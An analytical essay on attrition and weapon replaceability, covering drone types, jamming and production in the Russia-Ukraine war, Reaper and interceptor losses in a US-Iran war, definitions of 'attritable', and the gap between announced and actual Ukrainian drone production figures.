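# Attrition, replaceability and the value of autonomous weapons in long wars

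## Drones, attrition and the war in Ukraine

Attrition, in military usage, means wearing an enemy down by destroying people and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them. Russia and Ukraine have fought this way for most of the time since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and the characteristic weapon of their war is the drone, an uncrewed vehicle. The smallest armed drones cost a few hundred dollars, and factories make them by the million. An army may wait months or years to replace a tank or a fighter jet, but a crew that loses a small drone uses the next one. Armies have always used up ammunition this way, but small drones also carry cameras, are flown by pilots and can travel many kilometres.

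### Long wars and short ones

Losses alone do not decide a war of attrition. Fox argues in *A Theory of Attrition* that an army wins by causing more losses than the enemy can sustain, relative to its own ability to generate and maintain resources. An army that loses 1,000 vehicles a year and receives 1,200 is growing, while one that loses 300 and receives 100 is running out of vehicles, though it has lost far fewer. A loss figure therefore means little without the replacement rate, the number of usable weapons that reach units in a given period to replace losses.

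A short war ends before factories matter, so each side fights with the weapons, shells and trained people it had at the start. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European land forces, warns against planning for short wars. Germany's early victories in the Second World War depended on particular circumstances, and Allied industry, above all American industry, decided the long war that followed. The Gulf War of 1991 seems a better model of quick victory. Finabel responds by citing the long insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan, but this point is weaker because, although those wars lasted longer than planned, factory output did not decide them.

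According to *The Attritional Art of War*, an essay from the British defence institute RUSI, wars of attrition need industry that can replace losses, enough territory to absorb a series of defeats, and technology that keeps armies from moving fast on the ground. The war in Ukraine meets these conditions. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) describes a 1,200-kilometre front along which Russia occupied between 4,300 and 4,800 square kilometres in the fourth year of the war. Spread evenly along the front, that is a strip about four kilometres deep.

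Stockpiles still matter in a long war until they run out. *Red Star Rising* (Connolly, 2026) finds that Russia has rebuilt the size of its forces by relying heavily on Soviet-era equipment, which is in finite supply. Ukraine's air defence shows how weapons can be used faster than factories replace them. According to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*, Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the most advanced Patriot interceptor missiles in 2025, and Ukraine alone used about 700 in four months of the following winter.

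### The drones and their jobs

People still fly most of the drones in this war, or at least choose their targets. The most common armed type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot wears a headset, steers through a live video feed and usually crashes the drone into the target. Some FPV drones scout or drop munitions instead, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Just Security puts the price of an FPV drone at $300 to $400.

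Reconnaissance drones find the targets. Many are commercial camera drones that soldiers have modified. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, quotes an operator of a Mavic, a Chinese quadcopter. The operator said it could fly 3 kilometres off the shelf and, after modification, 15 kilometres out and back with luck and no interference. Larger fixed-wing drones such as Ukraine's Shark-M and Russia's Orlan-10 watch wider areas. All of these drones also help correct artillery fire, so gunners often need a few rounds where they once needed dozens.

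Heavy bombers are multi-rotor drones that drop their load and return. Ukraine's Vampire carries up to 15 kilograms over as much as 40 kilometres and costs about $20,000. It flies mostly at night because it is large enough for soldiers to shoot at with small arms in daylight. These drones also lay mines and carry food and ammunition to infantry whom trucks cannot reach.

Long-range attack drones fly one way over hundreds of kilometres, carrying a warhead large enough to damage a power station. Russia's main model is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia calls the Geran. Molloy puts its price at $35,000, and Just Security puts it at up to $50,000. Ukrainian models have hit targets more than 1,500 kilometres from the front, and the most expensive Ukrainian drones cost around $400,000.

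The Shahed led to the development of interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. Molloy puts their cost at $1,000 to $5,000 each. A Patriot missile that does the same job costs more than $3 million. Interceptors have a short range, and their pilots struggle at night or in fog unless a radar crew guides them to the target.

On the ground, small robots carry supplies forward and bring the wounded back, which spares soldiers the trip. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites the Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that the robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026. Neither robots nor aircraft have replaced infantry, and Molloy repeats an old army saying that a drone cannot hold ground.

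### From launch to impact

An FPV attack typically starts with a reconnaissance crew, which spots a vehicle or a group of soldiers and passes on the position. The FPV crew works from cover some kilometres away. It sets its antenna apart from the pilot, because radio emissions reveal where they come from and both armies hunt drone crews. Once the drone takes off, the pilot knows the scene only from a small video image in the headset and the reconnaissance crew's reports.

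Near the target, the pilot has little time to decide whether this is the vehicle that the other crew reported, whether it is still worth hitting, and where to hit it. Pilots often aim for the hatch of an armoured vehicle. They can turn away until the last moment. When the drone strikes, the charge explodes and the pilot loses the picture, but a reconnaissance drone still overhead shows what the hit achieved. The attack is very quick for the person targeted. A soldier interviewed by The Star had no time to raise his rifle before the drone glanced off his helmet and blew up beside his leg.

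The whole sequence depends on two radio signals, the pilot's commands to the drone and the video it sends back. Either can fail without enemy interference. If the drone drops behind a building or into a cellar, it loses its line of sight to the operator and therefore the link.

### Jamming and the two main answers to it

Jamming blocks or corrupts the radio and satellite signals a drone depends on. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret compares a drone's signal to a song playing from a speaker. The crude way to jam it is to bring a bigger speaker. A subtler way is to play a second rapper at the same speed, so that the listener cannot separate the two voices. Soldiers can also send a drone false commands, which is called spoofing. For a while, Secret's unit sent Russian drones a command to disconnect from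 their operators and reconnect. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell.

Some jammed drones are programmed to fly on, while others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit learned to make the second kind circle until they ran out of fuel by switching its jammer on and off. Jamming is a bigger problem for FPV pilots. Defenders tend to put jammers close to whatever they want to protect, so the link is most likely to break on the final approach, when the pilot most needs it.

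One way to avoid jamming is to control a drone by cable instead of radio. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a hair-thin glass cable behind it, which carries commands and video that jammers cannot disrupt. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, documented the first Russian examples on 7 March 2024, and Molloy reports that Ukraine copied them within a week. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had already built one in 2022, but found that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, more than twice today's price for a whole FPV drone. Range grew once the cable became affordable. In January 2026, 15 to 25 kilometres was typical, and Molloy cites later cases of 40 to 50.

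The cable also lets a pilot follow soldiers down stairs and into basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose contact. But the spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and is less agile, and the cable snags. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers brought the drones down with shotguns.

The other main answer is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, cite Ukraine's TFL-1, which can continue an attack on its own if jamming cuts the link after a person has picked the target. Once the link is gone, nobody can call the attack off, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. But a person has still chosen the target, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated,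 selects and attacks targets without further human action. Few weapons in this war meet that description. An interceptor operator told Molloy that all the producers were working towards full autonomy but "they are not there yet".

Neither answer is likely to be the last. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk.

### From scarce shells to the main cause of losses

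By Molloy's count, seven Ukrainian companies were together making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. Both armies began to use FPV drones late that year. The drones appealed to Ukraine partly because it was short of artillery shells, and a drone that cost a few hundred dollars could do some of the same work. The Institute for the Study of War judged that by 2023 neither army could do without them.

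In 2024, Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its military for drones. Mass production of FPV drones also began that year, according to Euromaidan Press. Fibre-optic drones spread along the front in 2025. That June, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine sent 117 FPV drones against five airbases deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, the drones were worth about $117,000 in total and damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft.

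The lead in the drone war has changed hands often. In December 2025 the Atlantic Council published Kirichenko's *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (2025). By May 2026 Kirichenko had reached the opposite conclusion in *From Moscow to Crimea, Ukraine is winning the drone war against Russia* (2026). There was evidence for the change. The Institute for the Study of War confirmed 41 Ukrainian mid-range strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones*, and Horowitz and colleagues describe strikes that now reach 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front.

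Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) tracked Russian launches week by week in *A war of drones* and found that Ukraine's interceptors had gained the upper hand by late spring. Russia replied with jet-powered drones, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that got through rose. On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

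By mid-2026 drones had become the main cause of losses. According to Molloy, drones account for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damages or destroys and about 80% of battlefield casualties. Horowitz and colleagues put their share of casualties in the front-line zone at 75 to 85%, and the Kyiv Independent gives a figure of around 80%. All three sources may rely on the same Ukrainian military data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

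### The war in December 2026

The front has almost stopped moving. The Institute for the Study of War assessed that Russia lost more ground than it took in October, for the second month running (cited in Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). The institute put Russia's net gain in November at just under 20 square kilometres (cited in Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). Ukraine's General Staff estimates that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month.

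Russia has stepped up ballistic missile attacks on Ukrainian cities, taking advantage of the shortage of Patriot missiles. Fenbert (2026) writes in *Destroying Russian ballistic missile launchers, disabling oil refineries* that 2026 has been the deadliest year for Ukrainians since 2022. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough, and that the parties had set no date for the next round by 4 December.

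Most of the numbers in this war come from the governments fighting it, so readers should treat them as claims. The 68,104 figure is one army's count of the other's casualties. Drapatyi says Ukrainian strikes have taken 57% of Russia's oil refining offline, while Molloy, writing about the first half of the year, gives nearly 40% in one place and about a third in another. Even friendly sources disagree on how many FPV drones Ukraine made in 2025. Molloy gives 4.5 million and Just Security about 3 million. Exact totals are seldom safe to use, though orders of magnitude and directions of change usually are.

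In the Second World War, the side with the larger steelworks, shipyards and assembly lines could replace what it lost, which did much to decide the outcome. Ukraine has a far smaller economy than Russia but has held a 1,200-kilometre front with the help of weapons from more than 500 mostly private companies. This raises the question of whether cheap replacement makes military power less dependent on heavy industry, or only makes it dependent on other factories, such as the Chinese plants that make drone motors and magnets.

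The other question is whether armies are giving up human control because of their losses. Human control here means the decisions a person still makes about finding, choosing, approving and stopping an attack. Jamming cuts pilots off from their drones, and both armies try to kill the pilots. Software that needs neither a link nor a pilot would solve both problems. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can already find, select and strike targets with no operator, and that self-guiding Russian drones struck Kyiv on 2 December, though those drones did not necessarily use that ability. Armies that lose drones and crews at this rate have an obvious reason to want it, but evidence is needed to show whether they are giving up human control for that reason.

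## What makes a weapon replaceable

Cheap, expendable, attritable and replaceable mean different things, though writers on drones often use them interchangeably. A cheap weapon has a low unit price. A weapon is expendable if the army means to use it only once, as with an artillery shell or an FPV drone that crashes into its target. It is attritable if the army means to bring it home and use it again, but can accept losing it because a replacement will arrive in time. It is replaceable if new units reach the troops about as fast as they use up or lose the old ones.

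A weapon can be expendable, cheap or replaceable without being all three. A Patriot interceptor missile is expendable but expensive. The last ten units of a discontinued camera drone are cheap but cannot be replaced.

### A popular word with no official meaning

The term "attritable" causes the most confusion. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024) traces its first appearance in official Pentagon programme documents to a 1999 test report on the Predator, an American surveillance drone. The testers called the Predator attritable because each aircraft cost less than $3.5 million and losing one over enemy territory would not give away sensitive technology. They did not consider how quickly the manufacturer could deliver a replacement.

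The US Air Force later placed attritable aircraft between expendable aircraft, which fly once and cost very little, and sophisticated aircraft, which fly many missions and cost a great deal, and which commanders are very reluctant to lose. Attritable aircraft fly between 1 and 100 missions and cost $2 million to $20 million. At $20 million, one attritable aircraft costs as much as 50,000 FPV drones at $400 each.

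According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon calls reusable aircraft "attritable" if they are affordable enough for a commander to tolerate putting them at risk. The House version of the defence bill for 2024 would have capped the price of an attritable "collaborative combat aircraft", a drone that flies alongside crewed fighters, at $10 million. The Air Force objected, and the final law left the cap out. A year later the House Armed Services Committee complained that the definition "remains ambiguous" and told each service to explain what the term meant in dollars.

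Researchers and the Pentagon have both used "attritable" inconsistently. Milonas and colleagues count a $39,800 army quadcopter as attritable under the Pentagon's definition, although they say that definition covers systems costing $2 million to $20 million. The first drone that the Pentagon publicly named for Replicator, its programme to field thousands of "attritable autonomous" systems, was the Switchblade 600, which costs about $100,000 and is expendable rather than attritable because it explodes when it hits its target.

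In July 2026, James Giordano and John Bitterman of the US National Defense University wrote in Small Wars Journal that no American statute, regulation or formal policy yet defined "attritable". *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* proposes that an attritable system is one designed to do its job and return when possible, but whose loss is acceptable because industry can produce and deliver replacements at the pace of combat. The essay also proposes a seven-level scale.

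| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fully expendable | Used once, with no expectation of recovery |
| 2 | Low-value expendable | High-volume system whose loss is routine |
| 3 | Medium expendable | More advanced technology; speed of replacement matters most |
| 4 | Light attritable | Routine loss tolerable; production can surge despite disruption |
| 5 | Core attritable | Loss acceptable if replacement matches the pace of combat |
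| 6 | Heavy attritable | Higher value; loss tolerable only with strong mitigation |
| 7 | Sovereign imperative | Irreplaceable national asset |

The definition is better than a price range because it includes replacement. The scale is less successful because it ranks weapons both by whether the army expects them back and by how hard they are to replace. A single-use missile that takes three years to build belongs at level 1 by the first measure and close to level 7 by the second. Giordano and Bitterman would settle such cases by scoring each weapon on criteria such as materials, producibility and the risk of capture. They leave the weights open for discussion, so two officials could still put the same drone at different levels.

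### Affordable mass as a rate

The US Air Force adopted the phrase "affordable mass" in 2023 for its plan to field large numbers of lower-cost aircraft. In *From Slogan to Standard*, Benitez (2026), a former Air Force officer, defines it as a force's ability to replace weapons at least as quickly as it should expect to lose them in combat. This requires enough weapons to absorb the first losses, enough in store to cover near-term demand, and an industrial base that can replace losses before the force's combat power declines. A force that cannot replace its losses in time does not have affordable mass, however many weapons it owns and however little each one cost.

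Replaceability can be divided into expendability, replenishment and reconstitution. Expendability here means a commander's willingness to send a weapon where the enemy may destroy it, so even a bomber that is supposed to return can be expendable. Replenishment means replacing losses in the near term from existing stocks. Reconstitution means rebuilding the force through new production. Each depends on the next, because a commander can risk a weapon repeatedly only if the depot holds another, and the depot can keep supplying them only if a factory restocks it.

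Benitez runs Purple Rhombus, a start-up that aims to mass-produce attritable drones, and he discloses this interest. His definition favours companies like his that design for volume, and he also wants the Pentagon to buy steadily in peacetime. But his own products could fail his test, and anyone can check the arithmetic behind it.

Affordable mass is also different from attritability, though people confuse the two. An air force can want many aircraft without readily accepting the loss of any. In TWZ's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative*, an Air Force official described the service's new drones as affordable mass and called it a common misconception that they were attritable.

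### Stock and flow

Benitez gives no formula, but his reasoning fits a simple one. Suppose an army begins the month with S weapons, loses a share L of them during the month and receives P new ones. Then:

next month's stock = S × (1 − L) + P

The stock, S, stops changing when monthly losses, L × S, equal monthly deliveries, P, where L is the share of the stock lost each month. It therefore settles at S = P / L. With 250 deliveries a month and monthly losses of 10%, the army ends up with 250 / 0.10 = 2,500 weapons. A larger stock shrinks towards 2,500 because losses exceed deliveries, and a smaller one grows towards it. The gap closes by a tenth each month, so it halves in a little under seven months.

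Without production, a fleet that keeps taking losses eventually shrinks to zero. One of 187 aircraft that loses 5% a month has 187 × 0.95¹², or about 101, left after a year.

| Starting stock | Deliveries a month | Monthly loss | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 10% | 3,829 | 3,206 | 2,699 |
| 500 | 250 | 10% | 1,437 | 1,935 | 2,340 |
| 187 | 0 | 5% | 137 | 101 | 55 |

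If two armies lose and receive weapons at the same rates, one that starts with ten times as many as the other is only about 15% ahead after two years. But at six months it still has well over twice as many, and the other army may not survive long enough to catch up.

The formula also shows that the short version of Benitez's definition is incomplete. If losses are a fixed share of the stock, any army with some production will eventually replace its losses as fast as they occur. With 25 deliveries a month and 10% losses, the stock settles at 250 weapons, which may be far too few to hold a front. The army therefore has to calculate the deliveries it needs from the size of the force it needs. If it needs 5,000 weapons and expects to lose 10% a month, it must receive 500 a month. Benitez covers this with his condition that combat power must not decline over time, which is the most important part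 of his definition.

Losses do not always rise with the number of weapons in use. An enemy with few air defence missiles may shoot down the same number of aircraft each month however many fly, in which case the stock changes by the difference between deliveries and losses. Commanders also influence the loss rate, L, because they can keep scarce weapons out of danger, though they then get less use from them. The supply rate, P, should count only weapons that reach units, which can be far fewer than factories could make. Drones that become obsolete in storage add to L, and new drones are useless without crews to fly them.

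For single-use weapons, L is mostly the share of the stock that the army chooses to fire. An army that fires its whole stock each month has an L of 100%, and its stock is one month's deliveries. An army that uses FPV drones as fast as they arrive is close to this case.

### Bombers, fighters, shells and chips

The American B-24 Liberator, a four-engined heavy bomber of the Second World War, was replaceable because of factory output, even though it was neither cheap nor expendable. According to Benitez, the US Army Air Forces lost roughly 100 to 250 heavy bombers a month in 1944, while a single plant turned out about 650 B-24s a month. On those figures, that plant alone could have replaced the worst month's losses more than twice over, although it could not replace the airmen.

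The F-22 Raptor, a stealth fighter, is also expensive, but nobody builds it any more. Benitez says that the Air Force planned to have 750, fielded 187 and has no way to buy more. The table above uses this fleet of 187, but its 5% loss rate is invented. Commanders have to treat each F-22 as part of a fixed supply, and Benitez argues that the fixed supply affects how they use the aircraft as much as its abilities do. He contrasts it with the F-35, a newer fighter still in production. The F-35 programme has built more aircraft in one year than the F-22 programme built in total.

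The 155 mm artillery shell, by contrast, is made to be used once, yet Western countries could not replace the shells that the war in Ukraine used up. Benitez says that both sides fired thousands a day, far more than planners had assumed. In May 2026, more than four years into the war, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee was still proposing to make the US Army expand its plants until they could produce 100,000 rounds a month (*H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). That is about 3,300 a day, which one army firing at the rates Benitez describes could use up.

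Interceptors for THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles, are an extreme case of a weapon that is slow to replace. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) reports that American forces have used hundreds of these interceptors in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Factories can make at most 96 a year, so every hundred fired take more than a year to replace. The Pentagon wants almost 2,600 over five years, which would take about 27 years at current rates, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Todd Harrison, who wrote its analysis, says that a single interceptor takes almost three years to make. More money now would therefore not produce extra interceptors in time for a war already under way.

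A cheap drone can still be hard to replace. Giordano and Bitterman point out that an inexpensive platform may depend on scarce materials, specialised semiconductors or a fragile chain of suppliers. Suppose a factory could assemble 100,000 drones a month at $400 each, but its only supplier of one chip delivers 20,000. The factory can make only 20,000 drones, however much it spends on frames, motors or assembly workers. Nobody could spot this limit from the drone's price, because the chip may cost only a few dollars. The Ukrainian company that built a fibre-optic drone in 2022 had a version of this problem, because the cable was still too expensive.

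Losing a cheap drone can also do lasting harm if its technology is secret. Giordano and Bitterman note that an enemy who recovers the wreck may learn how the software, sensors or communications work. The army can replace the drone within a month, but the enemy would keep anything it learned. The 1999 testers had the same worry about the Predator.

### The Reaper's changing status

The MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, is the hardest case because its status has changed more than once. It is a propeller-driven drone that can watch an area for hours and fire missiles. In April 2026 Benitez used it to show that the acceptability of losing a weapon can change over time. Twenty years earlier, the Air Force had few Reapers and needed them badly in Iraq and Afghanistan, so it could not accept losing them. By 2026 it had many, planned to retire them and did not intend to replace losses,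 so it could fly them in riskier places. Benitez called the losses in Yemen and Iran acceptable.

By June 2026 the Air Force was trying to buy Reapers back. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find*, report that its Reaper fleet had shrunk from 231 in October 2024 to 165 a year later and 135 in May 2026. The manufacturer, General Atomics, had fewer than ten new or nearly new aircraft to offer to any customer. The Air Force's storage depot in Arizona had no Reapers, but it held the remains of more than 50 old Predators, which mechanics had stripped for parts to keep the Reapers flying.

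The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that the US military had lost at least 45 Reapers in the Iran war, each costing $30 million to $50 million. The military had about 185 before the war, including 20 in the Marine Corps. With no production, the losses averaged about 5% a month over five and a half months, the same rate as in the invented F-22 example, though most came in the first three months. An official told the newspaper that some of the aircraft had crashed after losing their communications link, so enemy fire did not cause all the losses.

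Sources disagree about the earlier size of the fleet. Trevithick and Altman take their figure of 165 from budget documents, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028* gives 182 aircraft at the same date. Both put the fleet at about 135 in the spring, so it shrank by somewhere between 30 and 47 aircraft. Either way, the Air Force had no quick way to replace them.

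Benitez's example fits poorly with his own rule that a weapon is truly expendable only if the force can replenish it. The Air Force could not replenish the Reaper in April. Its losses looked acceptable because the service was using up a stock that it meant to discard. That reasoning works only while the service still plans to do without the weapon, and the Iran war overturned that plan. The Air Force's chief of staff called the Reaper the "most valuable player" of the campaign, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the service to limit retirements and have a larger fleet by 2028.

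General Atomics stopped building the MQ-9A, the version the Air Force flies, in 2025 after orders dwindled, according to The Washington Times (2026). A spokesman says the company argued against closing the production line. It now offers a different model, the MQ-9B, which would need new money from Congress.

Lieutenant General Chris Niemi, who runs the Air Force's modernisation, concluded in September that the service needs aircraft that are "more attritable", Janes reported. DefenseScoop says the service now plans to buy a cheaper successor to the MQ-9 Reaper, in large numbers and much sooner than planned. Sensors account for much of a Reaper's price, so Niemi also suggests, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*, that crews should be able to remove the successor's costliest ones before a dangerous mission. Whether an aircraft was attritable could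 then change from flight to flight, depending on the sensors it carried.

### What one more weapon is worth

These cases suggest that in a long war a weapon's value depends less on the unit itself than on the supply of replacements. If the army of 2,500 receives 100 extra weapons once, only 28 of them are left after a year. An extra 10 a month would eventually raise its stock by 100 and keep it there for as long as the deliveries last.

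The same holds for an enemy trying to wear the army down. If the enemy destroys 500 weapons in one raid, on top of the usual losses, the shortfall shrinks to about 140 after a year. If it cuts deliveries by a fifth, from 250 a month to 200, the army's stock falls towards 2,000 and stays there. An army that loses cheap drones by the thousand can recover from any particular loss, but it is vulnerable to lasting cuts in supply.

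Protection still matters because the number of weapons an army can sustain depends on its loss rate as well as its production. If the army reduces its monthly losses from 10% to 8%, its stock settles at 3,125 weapons instead of 2,500, the same gain as raising production by a quarter. Better tactics, tougher radios or jamming the enemy can therefore matter as much as a new factory. Armies can easily overlook this when a weapon is so cheap that nobody tries to save it.

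A production flow is also harder to maintain than a stockpile. Benitez writes that when a government orders weapons only in a crisis, suppliers move their workers, floor space and money to steadier customers and gradually lose the knowledge of how to make the part. He recommends that armed forces keep factories busy by firing more weapons in training, replacing equipment on a schedule and choosing parts that civilian products also use. His interest as a manufacturer shows most clearly here, since any manufacturer wants steady orders, but the Reaper production line gives his argument some support.

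American strategy has moved in this direction, but spending has been slower to follow. According to the University of Navarra's *The U.S. National Defense Strategy and the Return of an Attritional Approach* (2026), the strategy that the Pentagon published in January 2026 calls for preparing for long wars of attrition, whereas the 2022 strategy planned for small, short crises. In August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon had framework agreements with the makers of key munitions to raise production, but no contracts or funding for them to begin.

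### Do replaceable machines make war easier to start?

Giordano and Bitterman also argue that using force does less political damage to a government that can fight with machines, because voters and leaders react strongly to dead soldiers and weakly to lost machines. In their account, if engineers have designed the machines to be lost, officials get used to losing them, military action begins to look like an ordinary tool of policy, and leaders use it more readily. The argument is plausible, but they offer no data for it. They also do not distinguish a commander's decision to send a machine somewhere dangerous from a government's decision to go to war.

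There is decent evidence that commanders accept more risk with replaceable aircraft. The Pentagon describes tolerance of risk as the purpose of attritable aircraft. The Reapers flew slowly and often low around the Strait of Hormuz, within reach of Iranian air defences, and the Air Force kept sending them after it had lost dozens. A chief of staff would be unlikely to praise a crewed aircraft as the star of a campaign after losses on that scale.

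The Iran war is much weaker evidence about whether drones make governments more willing to go to war. President Trump ordered it, but the loss figures cannot show whether he would have done so without drones. A proper test would compare similar crises in which leaders did and did not have drones, and would account for governments that buy them because they already expect to fight.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits the claim badly. It began before either army used FPV drones in large numbers, and Russia has kept fighting despite its own very heavy casualties. Drones also cause most of the casualties in that war. The idea of bloodless losses applies much better when a strong country strikes a weaker one from a distance than when both armies have drones.

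Even in that setting, losing the machines had consequences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that shortages of weapons, including Reapers, limited Trump's military options against Iran and appeared to embolden its government. On 31 July he confronted his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the stockpile. The administration has asked Congress for $67 billion, but refilling the stocks will take years even if Congress agrees. The Pentagon denies that its stockpiles are running low. Reapers were probably a smaller part of the problem than interceptors.

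The consequences of losing machines therefore come late. When a government decides to fight, its depots are full and no families are grieving, so the consequences of using force seem small. Months later, the losses have left it with fewer options and a nervous legislature. A short operation may end before that happens, so the threshold claim is most likely to be true of short operations. A government that expects a long war and knows its replacement rates would foresee many of these consequences before the war began.

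## What the Ukrainian and Russian production figures measure

Governments rarely publish a replacement rate for their drones. They announce figures for planned output, factory capacity, signed contracts and finished drones. Journalists tend to call all of these production, although the figures for a single year can differ by millions.

### Six quantities

A plan is what a government intends to make or buy. Capacity is what factories could make if they had enough money and parts. Contracts are signed orders, and output is what factories finish. Deliveries are what the armed forces receive, including drones from abroad. Britain, for example, promised at least 120,000 for 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK MoD to supply 120,000 UAVs to Ukraine in 2026*). Use is what crews fly, and a drone that comes back can be used many times.

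In one briefing in June 2025, Rustem Umerov, then Ukraine's defence minister, gave three of these quantities. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says* reports that companies could make 4 million drones a year (capacity), that they would supply 4 million to the front that year (a plan), and that the army had received up to 1.5 million so far (deliveries). The 4 million figure alone does not show that, halfway through the year, the army had received less than two-fifths of the planned supply.

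The six figures do not always shrink in order from plan to use. In 2024 the ministry had contracts for 1.6 million drones, of which 366,940 were still due by the end of the year, according to Bukvy's *State contracts must get Ukrainian army 1.6 million drones*. Ukrainian factories made 2.2 million that year, and the other 600,000 presumably went to buyers outside those contracts, such as brigades and charities.

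Mislabelled figures are common. In June 2026, ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026) reported that Ukrainian industry had produced about 7 million drones in 2026, but that was the plan for the whole year. The 12.7% in the headline of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone output grew 12.7% month-on-month* (2026), published the same month, was the rise in the number of targets that drones had hit. NV's *Petraeus* reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a Kyiv conference in April that one plant had made 3 million drones "this year" out of 7 million that Ukraine could produce. He was comparing one factory's output with the whole country's capacity, and less than four months of the year had passed.

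### Ukraine's totals

The best-known series covers production of all types of drone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. Molloy's figure of 5,000 for 2022 covers only seven companies, so the jump to 2023 partly reflects a wider count. In January 2026, Deputy Defence Minister Serhiy Boev announced the plan to build 7 million that year. By April the ministry was speaking of more than 7 million, as Wall (2026) reports in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*.

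The figure of 3 million for 2025 counts only deliveries of FPV drones. Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, quotes Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, who said on 24 December that the forces would have received 3 million by the end of the year, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024. That implies about 1.2 million in 2024. Within a day or so, Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reported these deliveries as production, saying that Ukraine had "produced 3 million FPV drones".

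This probably explains part of the gap between Just Security's 3 million FPV drones for 2025 and the 4.5 million in Molloy's study. The 3 million matches the delivery figure. Molloy describes the 4.5 million as FPV production, but it is larger than the government's minimum of 4 million for all types combined, so it may have started as a plan or as a total for all drones.

Capacity is larger still, at more than 8 million FPV drones a year across over 160 companies, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (January 2026). The plan for 7 million drones includes all types, not just FPVs, so more capacity is idle than the two numbers suggest. The main reason is lack of money.

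Ukraine's larger claims depended on money it did not yet have. In November 2025 the government said it could make up to 20 million drones in 2026 with enough funding (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Ukraine*). On 2 June 2026 a deputy defence minister told NATO lawmakers that 4 million a year was nowhere near enough and that Ukraine could build 20 million if allies paid (Korshak, 2026, *Ukraine Calls on Allies to Help Massively Scale Up Joint Drone Production*). Six weeks later President Zelensky said Ukraine was already making 10 million a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*). No full year's output had come close to 10 million, so Zelensky was most likely giving the current rate, a forecast or capacity.

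*Pentagon Admits US Drone Production Remains Far Behind Ukraine* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gives a lower figure, estimating that Ukraine will make 6 to 7 million FPV drones in 2026, while the Pentagon plans to order fewer than 200,000 by February 2027. At 7 million a year, Ukraine would make 200,000 in under eleven days. The estimate supports the Ukrainian plan only if the Americans made their own count, and they may have started from Ukrainian numbers.

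Production plans are sometimes met. In July 2025 Zelensky set a goal of 500 to 1,000 interceptor drones a day. In December the Defence Procurement Agency, the Ministry of Defence's main buyer, delivered nearly 950 a day, according to the ministry's *Nearly 950 anti-Shahed interceptor drones per day*. That is about 29,000 in one month, and *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) puts output for the whole year at 100,000. Deliveries of fibre-optic drones have grown about as fast. The agency delivered 374,000 in 2025, and in 2026 it delivered more than 92% of that number by late April (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*).

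### Russia's totals

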